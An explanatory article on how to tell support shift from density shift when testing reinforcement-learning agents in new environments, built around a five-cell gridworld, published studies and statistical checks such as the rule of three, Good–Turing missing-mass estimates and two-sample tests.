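# Telling support shift from density shift when testing reinforcement-learning agents in new environments

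## Two ways a new environment can differ from training

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Developers usually train an agent in one set of environments, often simulated, and then test or use it in another, where it often does worse. In a support shift, the new environment contains situations that training could never have produced. In a density shift, it contains only situations that training could have produced, but in different proportions. A lower score doesn't show which shift occurred, and a measurement that works for density shift can be useless under support shift.

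### A gridworld with five cells

A gridworld is a toy environment in which an agent moves between the cells of a grid. The example here has five cells in two rows. The lower row holds Annex, Tunnel and Goal, from left to right. In the upper row, Start is directly above Tunnel, and Bridge is directly above Goal. The agent can get from Start to Goal in two moves, through either Bridge or Tunnel. A one-way door leads from Annex into Tunnel, so an agent that begins anywhere else cannot get into Annex.

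The *state* is the agent's situation, including everything that affects what can happen next. In this grid, it consists of the cell the agent occupies and whether the Bridge is open. An *action* is a move. After each action, the environment gives the agent a number called the *reward*, which here is −0.1 for every move, plus 1 on arrival at Goal. The *return* is the total reward over an episode (one run from beginning to end), so a direct run has a return of 0.8. Many papers discount later rewards. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts it to raise the expected return.

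Environments usually come in many versions, called *levels*, and the level stays fixed for the length of an episode. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses Procgen as its teaching example, a suite of video games in which a random seed determines each level. The standard Procgen protocol is to train on 200 fixed levels and test on the full distribution. In the five-cell grid, training draws a level with the Bridge open 90% of the time and a level with it closed 10% of the time. The agent always begins at Start, and it has learned to cross the Bridge when it can and to take the Tunnel otherwise.

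*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's *visitation distribution* as the proportion of time it spends in each state as the number of episodes goes to infinity. The agent visits three cells in every episode in the grid, so ten typical training episodes include thirty visits: ten to Start, nine to Bridge, one to Tunnel and ten to Goal.

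Two tests use the same policy. In the closed-bridge test, the Bridge is closed in nine levels out of ten. In the annex test, the Bridge is open in seven levels out of ten and closed in one, and the agent starts in the Annex in the other two. The figures below consider only which cell the agent is in, and they assume that an agent in the Annex finds its way out, though training doesn't ensure this.

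| Cell | Training | Closed-bridge test | Test ÷ training | Annex test | Test ÷ training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10/30 | 10/30 | 1 | 8/30 | 0.8 |
| Bridge | 9/30 | 1/30 | 0.11 | 7/30 | 0.78 |
| Tunnel | 1/30 | 9/30 | 9 | 3/30 | 3 |
| Goal | 10/30 | 10/30 | 1 | 10/30 | 1 |
| Annex | 0 | 0 | – | 2/30 | undefined |

The *support* of a distribution is the set of states to which it gives positive probability. Training and the closed-bridge test have the same four cells in their support, so the closed-bridge test is a density shift. The annex test has five, which makes it a support shift. The table divides each state's test probability by its training probability to give the *density ratio*. The Tunnel's ratio in the closed-bridge test is 9, which means the agent has practised there but the Tunnel is nine times as probable in the test as in training. The Annex has no density ratio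 because its training probability is zero.

Software can hide this. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) sets the ratio to zero by convention wherever the data have probability zero, to forbid extrapolation beyond the dataset. That is a reasonable design choice, but someone reading the output could mistake such a zero for a measurement.

A density shift can also be severe. If the Bridge were closed in only one training level in ten thousand, the Tunnel's ratio in the closed-bridge test would be 9,000. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey across several sciences, distinguishes a ratio that does not exist from one that exists but has no upper limit, which it calls thin overlap. Strictly, thin overlap requires infinitely many states, because a finite grid always has a largest ratio, but a ratio of 9,000 already causes much of the same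 trouble.

When states are continuous, such as the angles of a robot's joints, exact values almost never repeat, so nearly every test state is trivially new. Testing for support shift then requires choosing how close a state must be to the training data to count as within support. *Lyapunov Density Models* (2022) counts a state and action as in-distribution if their training density exceeds a chosen level *c*, so the boundary depends on *c*. It cautions that passing this check does not guarantee an accurate model or policy.

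### Four relations between the supports

*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four ways training and test supports can relate. The paper deals with classifiers, but the scheme also applies to states in reinforcement learning.

- The supports are equal, as in the closed-bridge test.
- The training support is wider. This happens if the Bridge is open in every test level, so that the agent never enters the Tunnel.
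- The test support is wider, as in the annex test.
- The supports partly overlap. If the Bridge is closed in every test level and some episodes begin in the Annex, then the test has lost one training state and gained a new one.

Fang and colleagues treat two supports as different only if the difference has non-zero probability. Their list omits the extreme case where the supports do not overlap.

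If the training and test supports are equal, or the training support is wider, every test state can appear in training, and enough training would eventually supply experience of it. If the test support is wider, or the two only partly overlap, some test states never appear in training, however long it runs. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. An environment has a good state and a bad state, and training begins in the good state and never leaves it. Two versions of this environment differ only in which of two actions is the better way out of the bad state. Both versions produce identical training data, so no learning algorithm can tell which version it is in. The choice of action begins to matter when a test environment sometimes puts the agent in the bad state. Methods that reweight training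 data to predict test performance also fail there, because they have no data from the bad state to reweight.

An agent may still act well in a state it has no information about. Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on a cross-shaped grid in four levels, each with its own background colour, and tested them on a fifth colour that could not appear in training. A standard agent solved all four training levels but failed in the new one, because colour perfectly predicted the correct action along the routes it had settled on. An agent that trained from many more positions in the same four levels did generalise, because colour no longer predicted the action. It succeeded because the new states resembled the old ones in the ways that mattered, which nobody could have confirmed from the training data alone.

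Support shift usually changes the proportions of the familiar states as well. Any probability the test gives to new states must come from familiar ones, so at least one familiar state must have a density ratio below 1. The familiar states would keep their proportions to one another only if their probabilities all fell by the same factor, which would be a coincidence because new states lead into familiar ones. Every run from the Annex passes through the Tunnel, whose share of visits triples. If the agent scores worse in the annex test, its inexperience in the Tunnel may be part of the reason.

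Research on image classifiers makes a similar distinction. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) measures "diversity shift" on features that only one of the two datasets contains, and "correlation shift" on features that both contain. One kind of shift dominated in most of the datasets it measured, and most algorithms that beat plain training on one kind did not beat it on the other. Correlation shift is related to density shift but should not be used as a substitute for it. It compares how labels relate to features, so a dataset that contains familiar features in new proportions, with the same labels attached, would have zero correlation shift.

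### The agent helps to choose its own data

A classifier's answers do not affect which image comes next. An agent's actions do affect which state comes next, and so the visitation distribution depends on the policy as well as on the environment. The probabilities of a whole trajectory $\tau$ (the sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ in an episode) show the two influences separately:

$$\frac{P_{\text{test}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{train}}(\tau)}=\frac{\mu_{\text{test}}(s_0)}{\mu_{\text{train}}(s_0)}\prod_t \frac{T_{\text{test}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{T_{\text{train}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{test}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

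Here $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states, $T$ the environment's transition probabilities and $\pi$ the policy. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) discusses a factorisation of this kind. Either the environment or the policy can change while the other stays fixed, or both can change together.

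A step that is possible in the test but impossible in training leaves the ratio undefined for every trajectory that contains it. Other test trajectories may be unaffected. If a new trapdoor opens in one test episode out of five, the other four can still be episodes that training might have produced. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they state that one such gap makes the two trajectory distributions mutually singular, which would mean that they have essentially no trajectories in common.

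The two tests in the table changed the environment and kept the policy. A support shift can also occur when the policy changes and the environment stays the same. If a second agent always takes the Tunnel in the original training levels, its thirty visits are ten to Start, ten to Tunnel, ten to Goal and none to Bridge. Anyone who used its data to evaluate the bridge-crossing agent would face a support shift. Wibowo and colleagues would not call this a distributional shift, because they reserve the term for a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the interaction, such as the starting states, the dynamics or the reward, and exclude differences that arise only because a policy has learned. Their definition suits a search for causes, but an evaluator who needs data about the Bridge lacks it whatever the cause.

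Weltevrede and colleagues call a state *reachable* if at least one policy would encounter it in training with non-zero probability. The Bridge is reachable even if the agent never goes there, but no policy would encounter the Annex in training. The support of one policy's visitation distribution is often much smaller than the set of reachable states.

It also tends to shrink as learning proceeds. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows the consequences in a maze with two goals, green and purple. The agent sees a coloured signal once, at the start, and must later go to the goal of that colour. Trained agents settle on one path for each colour. An agent can then forget the signal, because it can infer the colour from its position. At test time, Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that makes the agent slip from one path to the other, and the return fell. The agents could have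 switched paths in the original maze too, but by the end of training they no longer did. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, lists five earlier studies with evidence of the same effect.

Even a small change in policy can lead an agent to states far from those in its training data. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes how an agent learning to copy an expert can make a slight early error that takes it to a state outside the demonstrations, where it makes further errors.

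### Three things "never seen" can mean

People say that an agent has "never seen" a state in three different situations. Training may have been unable to produce the state, as with the Annex. Training may have been able to produce it but, by chance, never did. Or the state may have come up too few times for the agent to learn much about it, so "never" is an exaggeration.

Suppose again that the Bridge is closed in one training level in ten thousand. After a thousand training episodes, there is a 90 percent chance that the agent has never entered the Tunnel. If so, its log contains no visits to either the Tunnel or the Annex. After a hundred thousand episodes, the agent will have entered the Tunnel about ten times but still won't have entered the Annex.

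Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem as a question of positivity, the assumption that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, separate deterministic violations, where a kind of patient could not have received the treatment, from stochastic ones, where the sample happens to contain no such case. Their worked example has a subgroup of fifteen people who all received the same one of two possible actions. This result is consistent with both a population in which the other action was impossible and one in which it had a probability of 1 percent. In the second population, fifteen independent draws would include no case of the other action 86 percent of the time, although Zivich and colleagues call such a sample "unlucky". They write that telling the two populations apart requires background knowledge or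 assumptions.

In reinforcement learning, people sometimes know whether a state is missing from the training data by chance or because it was impossible. Whoever programmed the grid knows about the one-way door, but someone who has only the log does not. Running standard tests for a change of distribution on the log would not help, because they come out positive under either shift, as Fang and colleagues point out. The difference also determines whether more training data would help, since a larger sample makes chance absences less likely but still cannot contain impossible states.

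The line between the two shifts is exact in theory, because a probability is either zero or it isn't, but in data it is a matter of degree. Lu and colleagues show this by altering their two-state example so that training can lead from the good state to the bad one, with probability $2^{-H}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. For thirty steps, that is about one in a billion. The training support now includes every state, so the support shift has formally become a density shift, but the learner would still need exponentially many samples to learn anything about the bad state. Lu and colleagues therefore also use "support shift" more broadly, for states that are common in the test and extremely hard to reach in training.

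The distinction is even harder to draw when states are continuous. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) notes that a near-zero probability has much the same practical consequences as zero, and that for continuous treatments the apparent support depends on how the analyst estimates the density. Two analysts who use different smoothing settings on the same training log can disagree about whether a test state lies inside the support without either having made a mistake.

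## Choosing which distributions to compare

The comparison of the closed-bridge and annex tests covered only which cells the agent visits. An evaluator could instead compare level settings, the pictures the agent receives, or whole episodes. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same test.

### Three tests and their verdicts

Suppose the agent in the five-cell grid sees the grid through an overhead camera, and levels differ only in whether the Bridge is open. An evaluator closes the Bridge in nine out of ten test levels, compared with one in ten during training, and fits an orange lens to the camera. The level parameters undergo a density shift, since both Bridge settings occurred in training. Because the lens makes every picture new, there is a support shift in the observations.

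The two verdicts can differ in this way only if something outside the listed parameters has changed. If the parameters fixed the probabilities of everything in a level, and the policy stayed the same, familiar parameters could produce only familiar pictures. Here the lens changed, and the list did not include it. An evaluator who listed only the Bridge would miss the Annex in the same way.

The reverse case keeps the old lens but lets moves fail, so that the agent sometimes stays where it was. Each move fails with probability 0.1 in half of the training levels, 0.3 in the other half, and 0.2 in every test level. No training level had the value 0.2, so this is a support shift in the level parameters. The agent still sees nothing new, because any run of failed moves could also have happened in training. The observations have only a very slight density shift. The chance that the first two moves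 both fail is 5% in training and 4% in the test, and the average number of steps the agent spends at Start is 1.27 in training and 1.25 in the test.

In a third test, the Bridge sometimes closes just as the agent tries to step onto it. The agent stays at Start and then takes the Tunnel. In training, the agent had been at Start both with the Bridge open and with it closed, but it had never gone from one situation to the other, because the Bridge never moved during an episode.

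| What the evaluator compares | Orange lens | New failure rate | Bridge closes mid-episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed level parameters | density | support | no shift |
| Initial states | density | no shift | no shift |
| Transitions | density | density | support |
| Raw observations | support | density | density |
| Learned features | depends on the network | density at most | density at most |
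| Visited states | density | density | density |
| Trajectories of states and actions | density | density | support |

The table assumes that the orange lens doesn't change the agent's route. In it, a state is the agent's cell plus the position of the Bridge. Strictly, the state should also include the failure rate, because it affects what can happen next. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore makes the level part of the state, and by that definition every state in the failure-rate test is new.

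Learned features are the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes from its input when choosing an action. A network that ignores colour would compute the same features from an orange picture as from a normal one, so the support shift would disappear. A fixed network cannot create a support shift that is absent from the pictures, because familiar pictures always give familiar features. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) discuss a test in which a piece of wall has been removed. They argue that if the agent's internal representation hardly changes, the agent will act as though the wall were still there. Comparing features can therefore help predict what an agent will do, but it can also hide a change that the agent should have noticed.

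### Why level parameters can mislead

Level parameters are often the easiest thing to compare, because the developers chose them, but comparing them doesn't show how much they affect the agent's experience. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measured this effect in a small empty grid where a hidden wind pushed the agent and varied between episodes. They had the agent act at random for 5,000 episodes and calculated how much knowing the wind would improve predictions of the next state, in nats (a unit of information).

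Knowing the wind was worth 0.871 nats when averaged equally over all positions, and 0.620 nats when averaged over the positions the agent visited, with every wind still weighted equally. It was worth only 0.077 nats when each wind was weighted by how often it brought the agent to a given position. The wind tends to carry the agent to one side, so the agent's position already reveals most of that information. In a second grid, moves failed with a hidden probability of up to 0.9. Knowing that probability was worth only 0.062 nats even when all positions counted equally, presumably because most of the seven available actions do nothing in an empty grid.

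These figures describe variation among training levels, and they would differ for a trained agent, which would visit other positions. They still show that a wide range of parameters can make little difference to what happens next. The wind result is also a reason to compare parameters and positions jointly. A test could combine a familiar wind with a familiar position that the agent could almost never reach in that wind. Each would look ordinary on its own, but the agent would have almost no experience of the two together.

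Widening the range of parameters does not necessarily widen the range of states. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, trained agents to balance a pole on a cart. Within an episode, the pole's length stayed fixed for some agents and changed for others. They divided the space of observations into 20,736 cells and counted how many each agent visited in training. Under every schedule, agents visited an average of between 6.54% and 6.83% of the cells, with no statistically significant difference, although some schedules led to better test scores. However, two agents can visit the same number of cells without visiting the same ones.

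Whether the agent is told the parameter also matters. Mráz and Biedenkapp trained a simulated two-legged robot with a payload in one of three fixed positions. Agents that received the payload's position as an input had an average test score of 31.0, against 91.9 for agents that did not. Mráz and Biedenkapp suggest that the first group overfitted to the three values it had seen. A new payload position gives those agents an input value they did not see in training, while it affects the other agents' inputs only through the way the robot moves. In the pole-balancing task, however, the agents that were told the parameter did slightly better, scoring 429 against 410.

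### Five components that can change

Wibowo and colleagues classify shifts by where they start. They split the probability of a single step into five factors, for the state $s$, the observation $o$, the action $a$, the next state $s'$ and the reward $r$:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

The first factor is a separate component only at the beginning of an episode, because every later state comes from the one before it. The five components are therefore the initial state, the observation mechanism, the policy implementation, the transition dynamics and the reward mechanism. Wibowo and colleagues do not distinguish between changes that produce something new and changes that only produce familiar things in new proportions. Either kind can occur in any of the five components, so an evaluator has to make the distinction separately for each one.

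For the *initial state*, a density shift means the agent starts in the same places as in training, but with different frequencies. A start in the Annex is a support shift. The initial state also includes the scene if it is set when the episode begins. Painting the walls orange would therefore change the initial state, while adding an orange lens would change the observation mechanism, even if the agent received identical pictures.

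The *observation mechanism* turns a state into what the agent sees. If the camera drops one frame in a hundred during training and one in ten during the test, that is a density shift. Testing with a lens colour that never appeared in training produces a support shift.

The *policy implementation* covers the step from the trained network to the action the agent takes. Developers might change it by rounding the network's numbers so that the network runs on cheaper hardware. When a policy picks actions at random according to its probabilities, rounding usually changes only those probabilities, which is a density shift. Rounding can cause a support shift if the policy always takes the highest-scoring action, because a different action may now score highest and the agent will take an action it never took in that state before.

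For the *transition dynamics*, the new failure rate is a density shift and the Bridge that closes mid-episode is a support shift.

The *reward mechanism* has a density shift if reaching Goal gives a reward half the time in training and a tenth of the time in the test. It has a support shift if Goal gives a reward of a size it never gave in training. Most policies do not receive the reward as an input, so once training has stopped, either change affects the agent's score but not its behaviour.

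### How three algorithms responded

Wibowo and colleagues tested all five components in a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles and one goal. They used three standard learning algorithms. DQN learns to estimate the return that each action will bring, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly. Each agent trained for 400 episodes, and one component changed after episode 250 while the agent went on learning. The changes were as follows:

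- The agent started on the right side of the grid instead of the bottom.
- Its view of the nearby cells slid by one cell in both directions.
- It chose actions from rounded network outputs.
- The obstacles, which had stood still, moved by one cell at every step.
- The penalty for hitting an obstacle shrank from 10 to 1, the reward for reaching the goal shrank from 10 to 1, and the tiny cost of each move grew a thousandfold.

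They summarise each response in a *shift adaptation score* between 0 and 1:

$$\text{SAS}=\frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\,Z_{\text{end}}}}{1+\dfrac{T_{\text{rec}}}{H_{\text{post}}}\,(1-\Delta_{\text{rec}})\,(1-Z_{\text{end}})}$$

Here $Z_{\text{end}}$ is the success rate at the end of the period after the shift. $Z_{\text{final}}$ is the average success rate over that period, moved partway towards the average before the shift. The denominator penalizes slow recovery. $T_{\text{rec}}/H_{\text{post}}$ is the share of the period that the agent needed to get back to a target, here 90% success, and it equals 1 if a struggling agent never got there. $\Delta_{\text{rec}}$ is the rise from the agent's lowest point to its final level, so a strong rebound reduces the penalty.

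| Component changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation mechanism | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Transition dynamics | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward mechanism | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

No algorithm ranked first in every test. DQN got its best score with moving obstacles, while the other two algorithms got their worst. Testing only that change would put DQN far ahead, but testing only new starting positions would put it last. Each score is an average of five runs that varied a good deal, so small gaps, such as those for the policy implementation, are weak evidence of a real difference.

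The adjustment in $Z_{\text{final}}$ also biases the scores by raising them for agents that did well before the shift. DQN succeeded in 96% of episodes just before the change and PPO in 73%. After the view slid sideways, DQN's average success rate was 44%, yet its $Z_{\text{final}}$ was 0.644.

Most importantly, the scores measure how well agents relearn, not how well an agent copes once its training has ended. Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate effect of each shift separately, but they calculate it from a success rate averaged over the last 50 episodes. One more episode can change this average by at most 0.02, so the measure could hardly have shown a collapse in performance.

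Wibowo and colleagues' reanalysis of RL-ViGen provides better evidence about finished agents, because this benchmark changes what trained agents see and allows no further learning. They compared two methods, PIE-G and SGQN, on tasks with a simulated robot hand. Under the harder colour changes, PIE-G lost about 30% of its success rate and SGQN lost 64%. Under the harder camera changes the order reversed, and PIE-G lost 81% while SGQN lost 43%. The percentages are approximate because they had to read the training scores off published graphs, but the reversal is large. It supports their advice to limit any claim of robustness to the components tested.

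The gridworld results can't show whether density shifts are easier than support shifts. A2C and PPO both scored highest when the outputs were rounded, which for them was a density shift. The other four changes were support shifts, since each introduced something that the changed component had not produced before. But this compares only one density shift with four support shifts, and nobody had matched the changes for strength.

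### Reachable and unreachable levels

The move to the right side of the grid is a support shift in initial states, because no training episode had begun there. The agent could still have walked there from the bottom during training. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the definition of a reachable state, one that at least one policy could encounter in training, to deal with cases like this. Two later papers use it to sort whole tests. They are Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, and its successor, the study with the coloured cross. If $S_r$ is the set of reachable states and $S_0^{\text{test}}$ the set of states in which test episodes start, then:

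- *reachable generalisation* means that every test episode starts in a reachable state, $S_0^{\text{test}}\subseteq S_r$;
- *unreachable generalisation* means that none does, $S_0^{\text{test}}\cap S_r=\emptyset$.

In continuous spaces, Weltevrede and colleagues count a state as reachable if some sequence of actions gets arbitrarily close to it.

An agent that starts in a reachable state can only get to other reachable states, provided the environment still works as it did in training. A policy that acts optimally in all reachable states will therefore act optimally in any reachable test, even if it is a lookup table that cannot generalise. This guarantee does not extend to unreachable tests, although training on more of the reachable states improved results there too in the Explore-Go experiments.

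Some tests fit neither definition. The annex test includes both reachable and unreachable starts. It also has a one-way door from an unreachable cell into reachable ones, a case that both Explore-Go papers leave out.

Even if every test state is reachable during training, the test can still be a support shift relative to the states a particular agent visited, because that agent may never have visited some of the test states.

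In a 2023 paper, Weltevrede and colleagues built both kinds of test in Four Rooms, a grid of four connected rooms. Its levels differ in the agent's starting position and direction and in the locations of the goal and doorways. The agent can move and turn but can't shift the goal or doorways, so a test level is reachable only if some training level has the same goal and doorways. The researchers took 40 training levels and changed only the agent's starting position and direction to make 40 reachable test levels. They then replaced the doorways in each of these with a layout absent from training to make 40 unreachable ones. Both test sets have the same starting positions, directions and goals, so comparing them on any of these would show no difference.

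### New levels from the same generator

The unreachable levels in the Explore-Go papers come from the same distribution as the training levels, and the papers call the task "in-distribution" for that reason. The apparent contradiction arises because there are two training distributions. One belongs to the generator, the program that produces levels. The other belongs to the finite set of levels that the developers drew from it. If the generator gives level $c$ the probability $p(c)$ and the developers keep only the set $C_{\text{train}}$, the agent trains on

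$$p_{\text{train}}(c)=\begin{cases}p(c)/Z & \text{if } c\in C_{\text{train}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $Z$ is the total probability of the levels they kept. Every level that they did not draw now has probability zero.

Suppose a generator can produce a million equally likely levels, and developers train an agent on 200 of them and test it on fresh draws. There is no shift relative to the generator, but 99.98% of the test levels will lie outside the support of the training set. Whether those levels also contain states that were unreachable in training depends on the environment. In Four Rooms, for example, a new level may have the same doorways and goal as an old one.

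The generator is the right comparison for estimating how the agent will do on average in future levels from the same source. An evaluator can draw more levels, run the agent on them and take the mean. To find out what this agent has experienced, the evaluator needs the training set instead. A level with an orange lens is outside both, so drawing more levels from the generator will never produce one.

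Papers use "in-distribution" in other senses too. Mráz and Biedenkapp apply it to any test value between the smallest and largest training values, even when training used only three values. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) samples an "in-distribution" test set that shares no levels with the training set. Wibowo and colleagues count any change of component between training and testing as out-of-distribution. Readers therefore can't tell from the label whether the agent had encountered the test levels before, or even whether it could have.

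### Start from the policy's input

An agent can respond only to what it receives, so an evaluator should first compare the policy's inputs in training with its inputs in the test. For an agent without memory, these are each observation, in the form the network receives, and any level parameters the agent is given. For an agent with memory, the input is the history of observations and actions. For example, when the Bridge closes mid-episode, an agent without memory receives two familiar observations in succession and should take the Tunnel as usual, whereas an agent with memory receives a history that training could not have produced.

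The next step is to trace any difference back to the component that changed, and the order of events helps:

1. If the first observation of an episode differs, the cause is the initial state or the observation mechanism, because nothing else has happened yet.
2. If the agent chooses actions with different probabilities after the same input, the cause is the policy implementation, provided that training has stopped.
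3. If the same action in the same state leads to different next states, the transition dynamics have changed.
4. If the same transition earns a different reward, the reward mechanism has changed.

A difference that appears late in an episode may have begun much earlier. Frost and colleagues point out that a change of dynamics in just a few states mainly brings the agent into unfamiliar states, where the dynamics are the same as before. The agent would then encounter far more new inputs than altered transitions.

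Comparing single inputs can miss a shift. Wibowo and colleagues give an example in which 70% of episodes begin with the agent on the left, and the camera reports its position correctly. After the change, only 30% begin there, and the camera swaps left and right. The agent's first observation is "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so the first observations show no shift. But the states have shifted in density, and the pairs of state and observation have shifted in support, because the agent never saw "left" while on the right before. The agent's first move can expose the change, since the picture now moves in the opposite direction. An evaluator should therefore record each input together with the action that followed and the next input.

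Steps 3 and 4 require the true state, which a simulator provides but a log of observations may not include. Wibowo and colleagues leave open how to identify the changed component from observed data alone. With a simulator, the evaluator can change one component at a time.

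## Testing whether new states lie outside the training support

After choosing what to compare, an evaluator can check whether the test contains anything that training could not have produced. The environment's rules are the best evidence, because the evaluator can use them to prove that a state has probability zero. One visit in a sample of training data proves that a state is inside the support, but the absence of visits does not prove that it is outside.

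### Start with the rules

If the developers trained on a stored set of levels, the evaluator can look up whether each test level is in that set. Comparing the contents of the levels is safer than comparing their random seeds, because two seeds can produce the same maze. If the question is instead whether the generator could have produced a test level, the evaluator can check the generator's settings. For example, a generator that draws friction values between 0.2 and 0.8 cannot produce a level with a friction of 0.9.

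For states, the evaluator can run a search:

1. List every state in which a training episode can start.
2. Add every state that some action could lead to, with positive probability, from a state already on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

In the five-cell grid, where a state is a cell plus the position of the Bridge, the search finds seven states. None of them is in the Annex, so the Annex is outside the support of every policy. To find the support of one policy, the evaluator follows only the actions that policy sometimes takes. The trained agent uses the Tunnel only when the Bridge is closed, so its support excludes "in the Tunnel with the Bridge open" and contains the other six states. An agent that still took random actions occasionally would visit all seven.

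Most simulators have far too many states to list, but the evaluator can still search for a route to a particular state. Finding a route proves that the state is reachable, but a failed search doesn't prove that it's unreachable, since the route may be longer than any the search tried. Proving that a state is unreachable takes an argument from the simulator's rules, usually about something that no action can change, such as the doorways in Four Rooms.

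The environment's code determines which states are reachable. If a physics bug lets a robot slip through a wall once in a million steps, the room behind the wall is reachable, even if the designers meant to seal it.

### How rare an unseen state must be

Often the evaluator has only a log. Suppose it holds $n$ independent draws from the training distribution, and a certain state appears in none of them. If the state's true probability is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the log:

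$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 draws without the state, the upper limit on its probability is 0.1% at 95% confidence. Drug safety monitors use the same "rule of 3" for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that a drug may still cause a side effect that was absent from a trial, and warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

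Both warnings apply to agents. If the Bridge is closed in one training level in ten thousand, 3,000 episodes have a 74% chance of including no visit to the Tunnel. The evaluator would then report an upper limit of 0.1% on the visit rate, ten times the true rate. The Annex would get the same limit, although its true rate is zero.

The rule needs independent draws, and states within an episode are not independent. In the grid, the 3,000 logged visits come from only 1,000 episodes, and only the Bridge's position varies between episodes, so the log supports a limit of 0.3% of episodes. Repeating stored levels also adds no new draws from the generator. An agent trained for a million episodes on 200 levels has still seen only 200 draws, and a feature missing from all of them could occur in up to 1.5% of the levels the generator produces.

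The limit also applies to a single state chosen in advance. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely states, each with probability 0.1%. About 50 of them will be missing from 3,000 independent draws, and their combined probability is about 5%. The total probability of everything missing from a sample is called the *missing mass*. The Good–Turing estimator, published in 1953, estimates it by counting the states that occur exactly once and dividing by $n$. In this example, about 149 states would occur once, so the estimate is 149/3,000, or about 5%, which matches the missing mass.

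The Good–Turing estimator can fail badly on a log of consecutive states. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) illustrates this with a "sticky" process that, at each step, stays where it is with probability $1-p$ and otherwise jumps to a state drawn at random. With a million equally likely states, $p=0.01$ and a log of 10,000 steps, the process visits about 100 different states, so the states missing from the log hold 99.99% of the probability. But because the process usually stays in a state for many steps, hardly any state appears exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is about 0.01%.

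Pananjady and colleagues correct this by leaving out a window of steps around each step in the log and checking whether the same state occurs anywhere outside it. The window should be longer than the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps after which the process's state barely depends on where it started. They prove that the mean squared error then shrinks about as fast as the mixing time divided by $n$, however many states there are. The proof assumes that the rules of the process stay the same, so it doesn't cover a log recorded while the policy was still learning. An evaluator who can still run the training environments can more simply freeze the policy, draw a fresh level for each episode and count each episode as one draw.

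The missing mass is estimated from the training log alone. An estimate of 5% means that about 5% of further states drawn from training would be absent from the log, but it can't be used to tell whether a particular test state is one of them.

### Why a two-sample test cannot settle the matter

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a version that uses a classifier. The evaluator labels training states 0 and test states 1, shuffles them together, and trains a classifier on one part of the mixture to predict the labels. If the distributions are the same, the classifier's accuracy on the rest should be close to 50%. Accuracy clearly above 50% means they differ.

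Kernel tests also check whether two samples come from different distributions, but without training a classifier. A kernel is a formula for how similar two points are, and the test compares the similarities within each sample with those between the samples. This gives one number for the distance between the distributions. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, object that such a number does not show where or how the distributions differ.

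Either shift would produce a positive result, as Fang and colleagues remark, and a stronger result is not evidence of support shift. With equal numbers of training and test visits, the best possible classifier using only the cell would be right 63% of the time in the closed-bridge test but only 57% in the annex test. The density shift in the closed-bridge test is easier to detect because it moves more probability, with eight visits in thirty changing cells, compared with four in thirty in the annex test.

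Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, study a curve that separates the two questions. In the terms used here, the curve gives the share of the test distribution that training could supply if every training probability were multiplied by $\lambda$:

$$\alpha(\lambda)=\sum_s \min\{\lambda\,P_{\text{train}}(s),\;P_{\text{test}}(s)\}$$

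At $\lambda=1$, the value depends only on how much the distributions overlap, and it and the accuracy of the best classifier can each be computed from the other. As $\lambda$ grows, any state with a positive training probability eventually counts in full, however rare it was in training. The curve therefore levels off at the share of the test distribution that lies inside the training support. The table adds a version of the closed-bridge test in which the Bridge was closed in only one training level in ten thousand.

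| $\lambda$ | Closed-bridge test | Closed-bridge test, Bridge rarely closed in training | Annex test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
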